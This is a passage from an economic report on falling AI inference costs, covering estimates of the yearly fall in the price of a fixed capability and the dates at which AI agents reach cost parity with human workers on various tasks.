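Gundlach, who also led the experiments on LSTMs and Transformers, tried with his colleagues to separate these causes. They collected the lowest token prices that Artificial Analysis had listed between April 2024 and November 2025, using copies of its pages in the Internet Archive. Epoch AI's records gave them each model's benchmark scores and the number of tokens it used. Multiplying tokens by price gave the cost of running the whole benchmark, and they then fitted this equation:

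log(benchmark cost) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × time

The score is on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. Their main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both cost and score, because a buyer would have little reason to choose it. The cost of a fixed score fell each year by these factors:

- 5.3 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5)
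- 11.7 on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems (5.3 to 25.9)
- 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real software (0.7 to 32)

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the fall in the price of a fixed capability as a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The software result is based on 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility of no fall.

To remove the effect of margins, they looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and host. Hosts compete to offer the same model, so their prices should stay close to the cost of the hardware. For open models the yearly factor was 4.6 in science and 4.7 in mathematics. They then divided by 1.43 for cheaper hardware, which leaves 3.2 and 3.3. In mathematics the full decline breaks down as:

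11.7 ≈ 3.3 (algorithms) × 1.43 (hardware) × 2.5 (competition and other differences)

In science the last factor is only 1.15. It is the gap between all models and open ones, so it would also include any technical advantage that closed models gained. If it does reflect competition, it cannot continue for long, because prices that fall 2.5-fold a year for two years through thinner margins alone must have started at more than six times cost.

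The estimate of about 3-fold a year for algorithms is close to Ho and colleagues' figure for pretraining, but it measures the compute needed to run a model and includes gains from distillation and better data. It also depends heavily on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues kept all the open models, including those that earlier models had beaten, the yearly fall in the price of a fixed capability in science shrank to 1.2-fold, less than their allowance for hardware. They suggest that the developers of the beaten models were aiming at speed or at different abilities. But excluding models that failed to improve on earlier ones will also tend to make a sample show a decline.

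The hardware allowance is uncertain too. Gundlach and colleagues took it from an Epoch AI study whose title gives the improvement in performance per dollar as about 30% a year, a factor of 1.3. They treated it as a 30% fall in cost, which is a factor of 1.43. Using 1.3 would raise the algorithmic factor in science from 3.2 to 3.5, and Epoch AI's newer hardware figure of 1.49 would lower it to 3.1. A larger correction may be needed because the hardware figures count FLOP, while running a model also depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its research from November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If hardware had improved in the same uneven way in 2024 and 2025, the factor left for algorithms would be only about 1.7 a year.

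### Why the newest models cost more to run

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. The newest models were often larger and reasoned at greater length. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

As with training costs, the price of a fixed capability can fall while the price of the best models rises. Suppose last year's best model cost $100 to run through a benchmark. If the price of a fixed score falls fivefold a year and the cost of the best score triples, a buyer can now get last year's best score for $20 or this year's for $300, which is 15 times as much. The rise is less certain than the fall, since only five to seven models set records on each benchmark.

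Some of the improvement in benchmark scores therefore comes from spending more on each answer. Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast scores rose with and without holding the cost of running the benchmark fixed. Holding it fixed cut the rate of improvement by about half in science, but by less than a fifth in mathematics and software. They think reinforcement learning may explain the difference, because it improved mathematics and software skills without directly making each answer more expensive.

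### An average price for everything on sale

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how fast prices fell across the whole market, as a statistical agency would for cars or computers. The data cover about 21,000 listed prices from 86 providers, starting in February 2024.

Agencies usually measure software prices with a matched-model index, which tracks the price of each product while it is on sale and combines the changes. The method fails when quality improves through new products. Suppose a company sells a model for $10 per million tokens and then launches a better one at the same price. The index shows no change because no listed price has changed, even if the better model's level of ability used to cost $20 and has therefore halved in price.

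A quality-adjusted, or hedonic, index captures this. Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability number for each model and fitted:

log(price) = α + β × capability + δₜ

Here β measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and δₜ is the price level in month t for a model of constant capability. He re-estimated the equation over successive 13-month windows and joined the results, because the premium for capability changed over time.

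Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model price index fell by 7% a year and the quality-adjusted index by 40% a year. These are logarithmic rates of 0.07 and 0.51, and the 95% interval for the second is 0.11 to 0.89. New models tended to launch at about the same price as the ones they surpassed, so all of the decline in the quality-adjusted index came from the growing capability of the models on sale.

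This also explains why the decline came in steps. Developers seldom change a model's price after launch, and Gundlach and colleagues found only one case among the proprietary models in their data, so the price of a given ability falls mainly when a new model is released. The trend in Zhu's index is a poor basis for a forecast because it depends on so few large drops. Two of the 18 monthly changes account for half of the index's total fall, and it did not fall at all in the last seven months. Moving the start of the period forward by one month lowers the yearly rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

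A 40% cut is only a 1.7-fold fall, far below the 5- to 10-fold fall in *The Price of Progress*. The main reason is that Zhu averages over every model on sale, including those few people should still buy, while Gundlach and colleagues follow the cheapest way to reach a given score. Zhu also gives every model the same weight, however much people use it. He had usage data for 56 models in 2025, and on that subset a simpler version of the index fell 7-fold a year unweighted and about 22-fold a year weighted by usage. The subset is too small to correct the main result, but the difference suggests that buyers moved towards the models that offered the most for their money.

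The measured decline also depends on the capability scale. Six of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones show patterns that could mean test questions had leaked into training data. Removing them barely changed the ranking of the models (the correlation was 0.998), but it reduced the price that the equation attaches to each step in capability, which made the measured decline smaller. Zhu's central estimates ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, or yearly factors of 1.4 to 2.4, depending on whether he included these benchmarks and how he treated errors in the capability scores.

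Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, by multiplying each model's price by the tokens it uses on a standard set of tests. The results do not even agree on direction:

| Method | Period | Yearly change (logarithmic) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months together | April 2025 to July 2026 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |
| 7-month windows | September 2025 to July 2026 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
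| 13-month windows | March to July 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |

A longer window needs more months of data before it yields its first price change, so each method covers a different period, and the last has only four monthly changes. Artificial Analysis measured token counts only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month, so his index cannot reflect any fall in a model's token use after launch. Every interval includes zero. In the first version of the paper, Zhu reported that the price of completed work had stopped falling and put the quality-adjusted decline at 0.73. He has since withdrawn the claim and replaced the figure, because the final month's prices came from a different source.

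### Different rates for different tasks

Estimates of the price of a fixed capability also vary widely between tasks. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes an early study in which the price per token at equal performance fell by more than a factor of 10 between April 2023 and March 2025. Gundlach and colleagues give the study's range as a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. They think their own figures are lower because they count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, start a year later and include many more models. Estimates also differ widely between coding tests. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every*, a forum post, reports that prices halved about every two months on two sets of coding problems. That is a factor of 64 a year, compared with 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified.

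A later Epoch AI report, *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026) by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, counts the tokens as well. They found the cheapest model that could reach each level of performance on five benchmarks at each date since 2023. The cost of reaching a given level fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. It fell by 39–43% a quarter in games (7- to 10-fold a year) and by 50–52% in mathematics (16- to 19-fold).

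Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a given level. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an average decline of 66% a quarter at that point and 32% two years later, though the pattern appeared in only three of the five benchmarks. In one case, the cost of answering a science question fell in less than 18 months from $0.30, with an OpenAI model from January 2025, to $0.0004. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first company to offer an ability can charge extra until rivals catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern. In their science data, the cost of achieving scores in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the cost for the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

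A forecaster who extends the early decline too far will make a large error. At 66% a quarter, the cost would fall about 5,600-fold in two years. If the logarithmic rate of decline instead slowed steadily to 32% a quarter over that time, the cost would fall about 350-fold. Few buyers would save even that much, because they would have to switch to the cheapest adequate model every time one appeared. Training aimed at benchmarks may also make the decline look faster than it is for real work.

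### Whether high inference costs last

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the rising cost of running frontier models will be a lasting burden. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), he reasons that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which users then pay for on every task. He also thinks that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. In charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model, 100 times more inference compute raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Since the second gain was about half the first, matching the first would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

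Epoch AI accepts that newly possible tasks often need long, expensive outputs, but expects this to be temporary. Developers can distil a leading model into smaller ones, train models to reason more briefly, and run them on better software and chips. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of roughly fivefold a year.

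Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price of a fixed capability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later. Epoch AI expects the decline to slow if models below a certain size cannot manage general work, and it notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle. On the returns to reinforcement learning, it notes that OpenAI's charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that a better algorithm more than doubled the slope in one study.

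Most of this disagreement disappears once the tasks are specified. Ord studied models that were the best available when they came out, so his argument applies to work that AI systems have only just become able to do. A buyer who always wants the newest ability faces high costs again with each new model, while an employer who needs the same kind of invoices processed every year benefits from the falling price of a fixed capability.

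### The series to use for labour costs

A forecast of labour costs needs the cost of work finished to the required standard. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), an economic framework for comparing models, defines *Cost-of-Pass* as the expected cost of producing one correct solution. If attempts are independent and checking an answer is free, this is:

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

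Price per token is only one of the three terms, so extrapolating it alone can overstate or understate future costs. In the FrontierMath comparison, the price per token rose nearly threefold while the cost of the result fell threefold, so a forecast based only on token prices would have been too high by a factor of almost nine after eight months. For the two Qwen models that Scher compared, such a forecast would have been too low, because the newer model used seven times as many tokens on the same benchmarks.

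The error compounds if token use keeps changing. Suppose that each year token prices fall fivefold and the number of tokens needed per task doubles, while the success rate stays the same. A task that costs $1,000 today will cost $64 after three years, but a forecast based on token prices alone gives $8.

For work that AI systems can already do, the best available series is the full cost of reaching a fixed score, as measured by Gundlach and colleagues and by Emberson and Roodman. Zhu's index of average prices suits a statistical agency better than an employer, who can choose the cheapest model that does the job. For work that no system can yet do, a forecaster has to start from the likely cost of the first model that succeeds and apply the fixed-capability decline only from that date. The frontier trend helps estimate that starting cost, but it is not a forecast for any particular task.

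The fixed-score series comes mostly from short questions with clear answers, while much paid work is longer and harder to check. Frontier costs may also rise because models are taking on larger jobs, which people would charge more to do too. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* therefore proposes expressing AI costs as a fraction of what a human would charge for the same task. According to one comment on the proposal, this fraction could be much higher for loosely specified work than for benchmark tasks, because AI systems look most efficient where feedback is quick and success is easy to recognise.

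## From an uncertain rate to an uncertain date of cost parity

An AI system reaches cost parity on a task when its work costs an employer no more than a person's work of the same standard. On top of the running cost of each completed task, the employer pays someone to check the output and to fit the system to the job. Parity therefore requires:

(running cost + checking cost) / success rate + set-up cost / number of tasks ≤ wage × hours

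Running and checking costs are per attempt, and the wage includes benefits and overheads. The formula again assumes that attempts are independent, and also that checking catches every failure.

Suppose a task takes a person two hours at $50 an hour, or $100. An AI attempt costs $10 to run and $15 to check, and half of all attempts succeed. The employer spent $20,000 on set-up and expects to use the system for 1,000 tasks. Each finished task then costs $50 for attempts and $20 for set-up, a total of $70, so the AI is $30 cheaper than the person. If the running cost falls tenfold, to $1 an attempt, the total falls only to $52. Better algorithms cut the running cost directly. They may also make a system more reliable or easier to set up, but the published rates of algorithmic progress do not measure that.

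A system also has to be able to do the work, so the date of cost parity is the later of two dates: when a system can first do the task to the required standard, and when its cost falls to the human level. Faster algorithmic progress brings both forward, so a simulation should use the same draw of the rate for both. If each date has a 50% chance of falling before 2032, the chance of parity by then is 25% if the dates are independent and 50% if one shared rate fully determines both.

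### How long the cost gap takes to close

Let G be the number of times more the AI costs than the person when a system can first do the task, and let g be the factor by which the AI's cost falls each year. After t years the gap is G / g^t, and parity arrives when that equals 1:

t = ln G / ln g

Take a task on which the AI starts out 100 times as expensive as a person, and assume that running costs are the whole of its cost. From the prices of open models on a science test, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms cut the cost of a fixed score 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. If hardware adds a factor of 1.3 a year:

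t = ln 100 / ln(1.3 × 3.22) ≈ 3.2 years

The fast end of the interval gives 2.1 years and the slow end gives 6.6. Using Gundlach and colleagues' own hardware factor of 1.43 gives 3.0 years, with a range of 2.0 to 5.9, so the choice of hardware figure matters little here.

The two ends of that interval lead to costs that differ about 1,600-fold after five years, but to parity dates only four and a half years apart. The table gives the years to parity for other gaps and algorithmic rates, with the hardware rate held at 1.3. The lowest algorithmic rate shown, 1.1, is roughly what Whitfill's correction for selection bias implies for pretraining.

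| Starting gap | Algorithms 1.1 a year | 1.54 | 3.22 | 6.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 12.9 | 6.6 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 25.8 | 13.3 | 6.4 | 4.2 |

The range of dates has a long late tail because the logarithm of the rate is in the denominator. With a 100-fold gap, parity comes 1.1 years earlier at the fast end than at the central rate, and 3.4 years later at the slow end. An error in the estimated gap also shifts the date more when progress is slow. If the true gap is ten times larger than estimated, parity comes 1.6 years later at the central rate and 6.4 years later at the lowest rate. Forecasters should report a median and a range instead of an average, because a few very slow simulations can pull the average far into the future. The formula also assumes that prices fall at a steady rate. If they fall fastest just after a capability appears, as Emberson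 and Roodman found on some benchmarks, the last part of a large gap will take longer to close than the first.

If the first system that can do a task is already cheaper than a person, the gap is below 1 and the task reaches cost parity as soon as that system arrives. Faster algorithmic progress can bring the parity date forward only by making a capable system arrive sooner. After that, it increases the employer's savings.

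### Long tasks and repeated failure

The success rate in the parity formula usually falls as tasks get longer. A simple model, which Toby Ord has proposed for AI agents, gives the system the same chance of failing in each hour's worth of work. If its time horizon at 50% reliability is T hours, it succeeds a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long. For a task of h hours:

success rate = 2^(−h/T)

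Let c be what the AI costs to run for each hour of human work it attempts, and w the human wage. If failures cost nothing to detect and the employer simply tries again, the expected cost of one success is c × h × 2^(h/T). Setting this equal to the human cost, w × h, gives the longest task worth automating:

longest task = T × log₂(w / c)

With T at 4 hours, a wage of $80 an hour and an AI cost of $10 an hour, the limit is 12 hours. The system succeeds at a task of that length one time in eight, so the employer pays on average for eight attempts at $120 each, or $960, the same as a person would charge.

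A tenfold price cut adds log₂ 10 × T, or about 3.3T, to the limit, which in the example raises it from 12 hours to about 25. Doubling T at the old price raises it almost as much, to 24. If running costs fall 4.2-fold in a year and T stays the same, the limit rises from 12 hours to about 20. If prices stay the same and T doubles every 131 days, METR's figure for the period since 2023, the limit rises to about 83 hours in a year. For long tasks, algorithmic progress therefore probably brings parity closer mainly by making systems more reliable.

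The limit in the example depends heavily on the assumption that checking is free. If a person needs 12 minutes, at a cost of $16, to check each hour's worth of attempted work, the limit drops from 12 hours to 6.5. A tenfold cut in the AI's price then raises it only to 8.9 hours. Even if the AI were free, the limit would not exceed 9.3 hours, because the employer would still have to pay someone to check the failed attempts.

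An employer can often avoid this limit by splitting the work. At the original prices, a 24-hour task attempted in one piece succeeds once in 64 tries and costs about $15,000, against $1,920 for a person. Six four-hour pieces, each checked before the next begins, cost about $1,250, including the checking. The limit therefore applies to the longest piece of work that nobody can usefully divide and check. However, someone has to specify each piece and pass on what the earlier ones established, and some work, such as designing a large system, may not divide cleanly.

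The model can overstate the cost of using AI because it treats a failed attempt as worthless, although a person may be able to finish a nearly complete one quickly. It can also understate the cost because it assumes that each new attempt has an independent chance of success. A system that misunderstands a task may fail in the same way however many times it tries.

### The price of a brain's worth of hardware

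Forecasters used the gap formula long before language models had prices. AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, published one such forecast. In *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Grace (2015) asked when hardware equivalent to a human brain would cost $100 an hour. Participants in an earlier workshop had considered three levels of detail most plausible for simulating a brain. These levels would require 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP a second, which at 2015 prices cost roughly $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour, respectively.

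The gaps were therefore three, seven and ten orders of magnitude. Grace assumed that the price of computing falls tenfold about every four years, which gave dates of 2027, 2043 and 2055. Nearly all of the uncertainty came from the size of the gap. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* uses a wider range of brain estimates and puts the hourly price between two dollars and $700 billion. At the same rate of decline, the price would take 46 years to fall from the top of that range to the bottom.

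These forecasts include no rate of algorithmic progress. A later estimate from AI Impacts makes the assumption explicit by defining software as human-level if it uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does. The resulting date is when hardware would be cheap enough if such software existed. The calculation does not estimate when anyone will write that software, or allow for software more efficient than a brain.

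The same estimate put the brain's computation much lower, at between 10¹⁶ and 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. Hardware that costs $2.6 million and runs day and night for three years costs about $100 an hour. To compete with a person earning that wage, hardware would have to provide between 4 billion and 130 billion FLOP a second for each dollar of its price. AI Impacts also thought prices were then falling only tenfold every 10 to 16 years.

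Nvidia's H100 costs about $30,000 and performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, or roughly 33 billion FLOP a second per dollar, which is within that range. Matching the brain with H100s would cost between about $11 and $390 an hour, before electricity and networking. Grace's lowest requirement, 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, would cost about $1,100 an hour. That is about one-ninetieth of the 2015 cost, whereas her trend implied a fall of about 300-fold by 2025. The two prices may be for arithmetic of different precision.

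By the lower estimates of the brain's computation, hardware has already passed AI Impacts' test, but AI systems still cannot do everything a person can for $100 an hour. Either the brain does more computation than those estimates allow, or AI systems lack the necessary software. AI systems also do many particular tasks for far less than the price of a brain's worth of hardware. The comparison has been a poor guide to cost parity in both directions, mainly because it leaves out the software's efficiency at each task.

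### Five orders of magnitude by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated a 0.4% probability that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less by 2043. They entered the forecast in a contest on such AI held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. They divided the path to such a system into steps, estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities.

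"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" gives a 16% chance to one of its required steps, that the running cost of an AI system falls below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work. It estimates that this would take an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude from hardware and software together. Five orders of magnitude over the 20 years to 2043 is a factor of 1.78 a year, the same as AI Impacts' long-run trend for hardware alone. If hardware improves 1.3-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve only about 1.37-fold a year.

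Allyn-Feuer and Sanders spread their probability over how much compute human-level work might need, with the brain as a reference point, rather than using a yearly rate of algorithmic progress. At Gundlach and colleagues' central estimate, costs would fall by five orders of magnitude in eight years, and at the slow end of their interval, in just under 17. Both periods end before 2043, so the 16% probability looks too low unless the decline soon slows or does not extend to harder work. Either is plausible, because the price data cover only 19 months and mostly short questions. If algorithms improved 1.1-fold a year, the same fall in costs would take 32 years.

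The size of the gap was also in dispute. In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one critic read the paper as assuming that an artificial system needs one to ten million FLOP for each firing of a synapse. On that assumption, the critic argued, GPT-3 should have behaved like a brain of about 1,000 neurons, and matching human vision should have taken millions of times more compute than anyone had ever used. In reply, the authors' side denied believing this about GPT-3 or believing that a system would have to simulate neurons precisely. They expected AI to surpass people at more and more tasks, but the first general systems to be expensive and uneven.

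Another critic argued that the cost step was already certain. Renting one of Nvidia's A100 chips cost $0.87 an hour, so a transformative system using 32 of them, which was a guess, would cost $27.84 an hour, slightly above the threshold. Sanders replied that it was overconfident to call the step certain.

Raising the probability of the cost step from 16% to 100% would raise the final probability only from 0.4% to 2.5%, so the way the steps combine matters more than this one estimate. The first critic objected that multiplying the probabilities ignores how success in one area can make up for failure in another. The chance that five independent, normally distributed quantities are all above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their sum is above average is one half. Cost works more like the sum, since very efficient algorithms can compensate for expensive chips. The reply was that each probability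 was already conditional on the earlier steps. But the first step, which the forecasters gave 60%, was the arrival of algorithms that could learn nearly any human task "with realistic amounts of time and compute". If that step succeeds, AI is already partway to being affordable, and 16% for the cost step barely reflects this.

Nobody can score the forecast before 2043. So far, prices have fallen much faster than the cost step required, which is evidence against that step but not much evidence about the others.

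### Fitting a system to the job

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied cost parity for visual tasks, such as inspecting products or reading medical images. They found 414 such tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and surveyed people who do them about how accurate the work must be. They used scaling laws to estimate what a sufficiently accurate computer vision system would cost, and compared this with the wages for the task.

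According to *The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings summary by members of the team, automation was technically feasible for 80% of vision tasks, but only 23%, measured by pay, were also worth automating. Most of the difference came from the cost of customising a general model for each employer. A bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients could save about $14,000 a year, far less than such a system costs. A large industrial bakery might save enough. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

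The researchers also projected how their results would change as systems became cheaper. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy quotes Neil Thompson, a member of the team, as saying that vision tasks would still take decades to become economical if costs fell 20% a year. SiliconANGLE (2024) quotes a faster scenario, in which costs fall 50% a year and machines gain the advantage in half of the tasks by 2026. Costs are divided by 1.25 each year in the first scenario and by 2 in the second. If a vision system cost the small bakery ten times what it saved, it would reach cost parity in about ten years at the slower rate and about three at the faster one.

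Both scenarios are slower than the 4.6-fold yearly fall that Gundlach and colleagues measured for open language models, but Svanberg and colleagues' cost figure includes data and specialist staff as well as computing. Suppose a system costs $300,000, of which $100,000 is for computing. If the computing cost falls 4.2-fold a year and nothing else changes, the system will still cost about $201,000 after three years, an average fall of only 12% a year. Brookings points out more generally that whichever cost falls most slowly becomes the bottleneck, and that costs have to fall exponentially for the share of tasks worth automating to rise by equal steps.

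Sharing a system can close the cost gap without any technical progress. If ten small bakeries could use the same system, each would pay a tenth of the set-up cost. The team estimated that systems sold across whole industries at competitive prices would have the cost advantage in up to 88% of vision work, measured by pay. Since then, companies have begun to sell general models that accept images and charge by the token, which spreads development costs over far more customers than a single industry has. Whether an employer can use one without much customisation depends on how accurate the task requires it to be, so the 23% is now a doubtful guide to what is worth automating.

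The original study also considered only full automation, by a system as accurate as the worker. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) examines when partial automation is the better choice. It rates more than 420 tasks by how many separate things a system has to judge and how many categories it has to distinguish. A system that helps zoologists identify animals, for example, makes one kind of judgement but may have to distinguish 500 species. If the last few points of accuracy are the most expensive, an employer may do best to buy a less accurate system and leave the hard cases to people. Part of a job can then reach cost parity years before the whole job does.

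The Brookings summary also questions how separate the two parity dates are. Scaling laws imply that developers could reach almost any level of performance at some price, so when AI cannot do a task, the reason may only be that a capable system would be too expensive to build. On this view, every improvement in algorithms is a cut in cost. This is reasonable for vision tasks, where the laws are well measured, but it is a much bigger assumption for work that no system has yet done.

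### When wages follow the cost of compute

All of these forecasts compare a falling AI cost with a fixed wage. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, argues that widespread automation would change the wage too. His economic model describes a world in which computers can do all valuable work and the supply of compute keeps growing. A worker's time is then worth whatever compute it saves:

wage = price of compute × compute needed to replace the worker

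The last term refers to the work within the person's skills that takes the most compute to replicate. People can still earn a wage after AI systems are able to do their jobs, because compute used for one task is unavailable for others. For people who work alongside AI on the same tasks, cost parity persists and sets their pay.

Algorithmic progress has a less obvious effect on these wages than on prices today. If better methods halved the compute needed for every kind of work, each unit of compute would produce twice as much and its price would double, so wages would stay the same. If methods improved only for accounting, the price of compute would hardly change and accountants' pay would fall.

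Restrepo's two routes to this world correspond to the two parity dates. If compute is plentiful and algorithms are the constraint, firms automate each task as soon as a system can do it, and wages can drop suddenly. If compute is scarce, systems may be able to do a task long before it is worth using them, and wages adjust gradually. Total wages end up at least as high as before AI, though their share of the economy's income shrinks towards zero. This assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources.

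Wage changes are likely to shift a forecast over the next few years only slightly. If pay for a task halved before AI reached parity, the ratio of AI cost to human pay would double, delaying parity by about six months if AI costs fall 4.2-fold a year. Wages could also rise and bring parity forward, because workers who do tasks that AI can't yet do may become more valuable as the work around theirs gets cheaper.

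In the long run the effect could be much larger. Restrepo distinguishes work that has to expand for the economy to keep growing from work that does not, possibly including hospitality and the arts. In his model, firms eventually automate all of the first kind, but people may keep some of the second because so many are available that their pay stays below the cost of the compute. AI systems could do that work, but it might never reach cost parity, because the model's price of compute levels off above zero.

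## Measured costs of AI agents and human workers

If AI agents already cost less than people for the work they can do, the rate of algorithmic progress matters less for cost parity. The best data on running costs come from software tasks, and two analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from these data. For most other work, paying people to check and correct the output costs far more than the computing.

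### Reading hourly costs off a chart

METR's time horizons leave out cost. To find the best that each model can do, METR gives it enough tokens for its performance to level off. In December 2025, Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked whether growing expenditure explained part of the trend. He defined an hourly cost for each agent:

hourly cost = cost of running the agent on a task / time the task takes a person

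An agent's hourly cost is the cost of running it on a task divided by the hours a human would need for that task. An agent that uses $20 of tokens on a task that takes a human two hours costs $10 an hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

Ord could not use METR's total spending on each model, because METR sometimes kept a model running long after it had stopped improving. He instead used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that plots each model's time horizon against spending per task. Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and lines further left represent lower costs. For each model, he drew the one of these lines that just touches the model's curve. The model's hourly cost is lowest at the point where they touch, which he calls the sweet spot. Beyond it, spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by less than 1%.

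He also marked a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. This point is closer to the conditions behind METR's headline figures, though he admits the choice of 10% is somewhat arbitrary.

The software engineers on the chart cost at least $120 an hour. At the task lengths where their hourly cost was lowest, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to $40 for o3. They cost far more per hour on tasks near the limits of their time horizons. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much in total. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour.

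o3 fails half of its attempts, so its cost per success is twice its cost per attempt, or $700 an hour, assuming that checking is free. That is nearly six times the human rate. This gap would close in about 15 months if costs fell 4.2-fold a year, and in about five years if they fell 1.43-fold a year, the rate corresponding to the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress.

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord considers this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs at the frontier are rising exponentially. If they are, practical use will fall further behind METR's trend, because using models for tasks at each new horizon will at first be too expensive to be worthwhile.

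The chart supports that claim only weakly. It covers few models, and Ord did not calculate a correlation or plot hourly cost against release date. Grok 4, released in 2025, had the same lowest hourly cost as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024. OpenAI's reasoning models looked the most expensive, but METR had estimated their prices from those of o1, and Ord suspects that the true costs were several times lower. On a later METR chart that shows tokens instead of dollars, the gap between OpenAI's models and the others was smaller.

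### Redwood Research's reply

In a 2026 reply, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, compared what an agent and a person cost for tasks at each model's 50% time horizon. It found that the ratio of agent cost to human cost has not risen. Newer agents use more tokens per task, but they also take on longer tasks, for which a person would charge more. Among the tasks that agents completed, the longer ones did not cost more relative to human pay.

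The reply also reports the trend in time horizons under a spending limit. If larger budgets were driving the growth, a tight limit should flatten it. With spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the trend barely slows. At Ord's human rate of $120 an hour, that cap would be $3.75 per hour of human work.

The reply's author admits that a selection effect weakens the comparison of completed tasks. An agent is more likely to complete a long task that suits it, and such tasks probably take fewer tokens. The long tasks that would have cost the most end in failure and drop out of the comparison, so relative costs can look flat even if a typical long task has become more expensive. The same problem affects any measure based on successful runs, including the comparison with experts' salaries in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The spending cap is less affected, because a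 task that would have cost more than the cap counts as a failure.

The two analyses disagree on one empirical question, whether an agent's cost at the limit of its ability has risen relative to a person's. Ord's chart suggests that it has, and the reply finds that it hasn't. The reply's finding is better supported, since Ord relied on a handful of curves with doubtful prices.

The rest of the disagreement arises because Ord asks what a model's best performance costs, while the spending cap tests how much performance a small budget can buy. A model's best performance can be very expensive even though slightly worse performance is cheap. Past Ord's saturation point, cutting spending 32-fold shortens the horizon by a factor of at most 32^0.1, or about 1.4. This is half a doubling, or roughly two months of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days. On the steeper part of GPT-5's curve, between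 $13 and $120 an hour, the same cut would lose about one and a half doublings, or nearly seven months. If newer models have curves of the same shape, the delay from cutting spending stays constant and the trend keeps its slope.

METR has proposed a measure called the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes as the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money, counting labour, the agent's running cost and compute for experiments. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Unlike a single hourly rate, the measure can reflect that an agent may be cheap for a quick improvement but expensive for a thorough one.

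### Running costs outside METR's tests

Other studies also find that agents cost little to run on work they can do. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) gave people and agents the same tasks from a range of occupations. The people charged $24.79 a task on average. An open-source agent cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. These averages include failed attempts. If checking the agent's work were free, the more expensive agent would be worth using as long as it succeeded more than about one time in ten.

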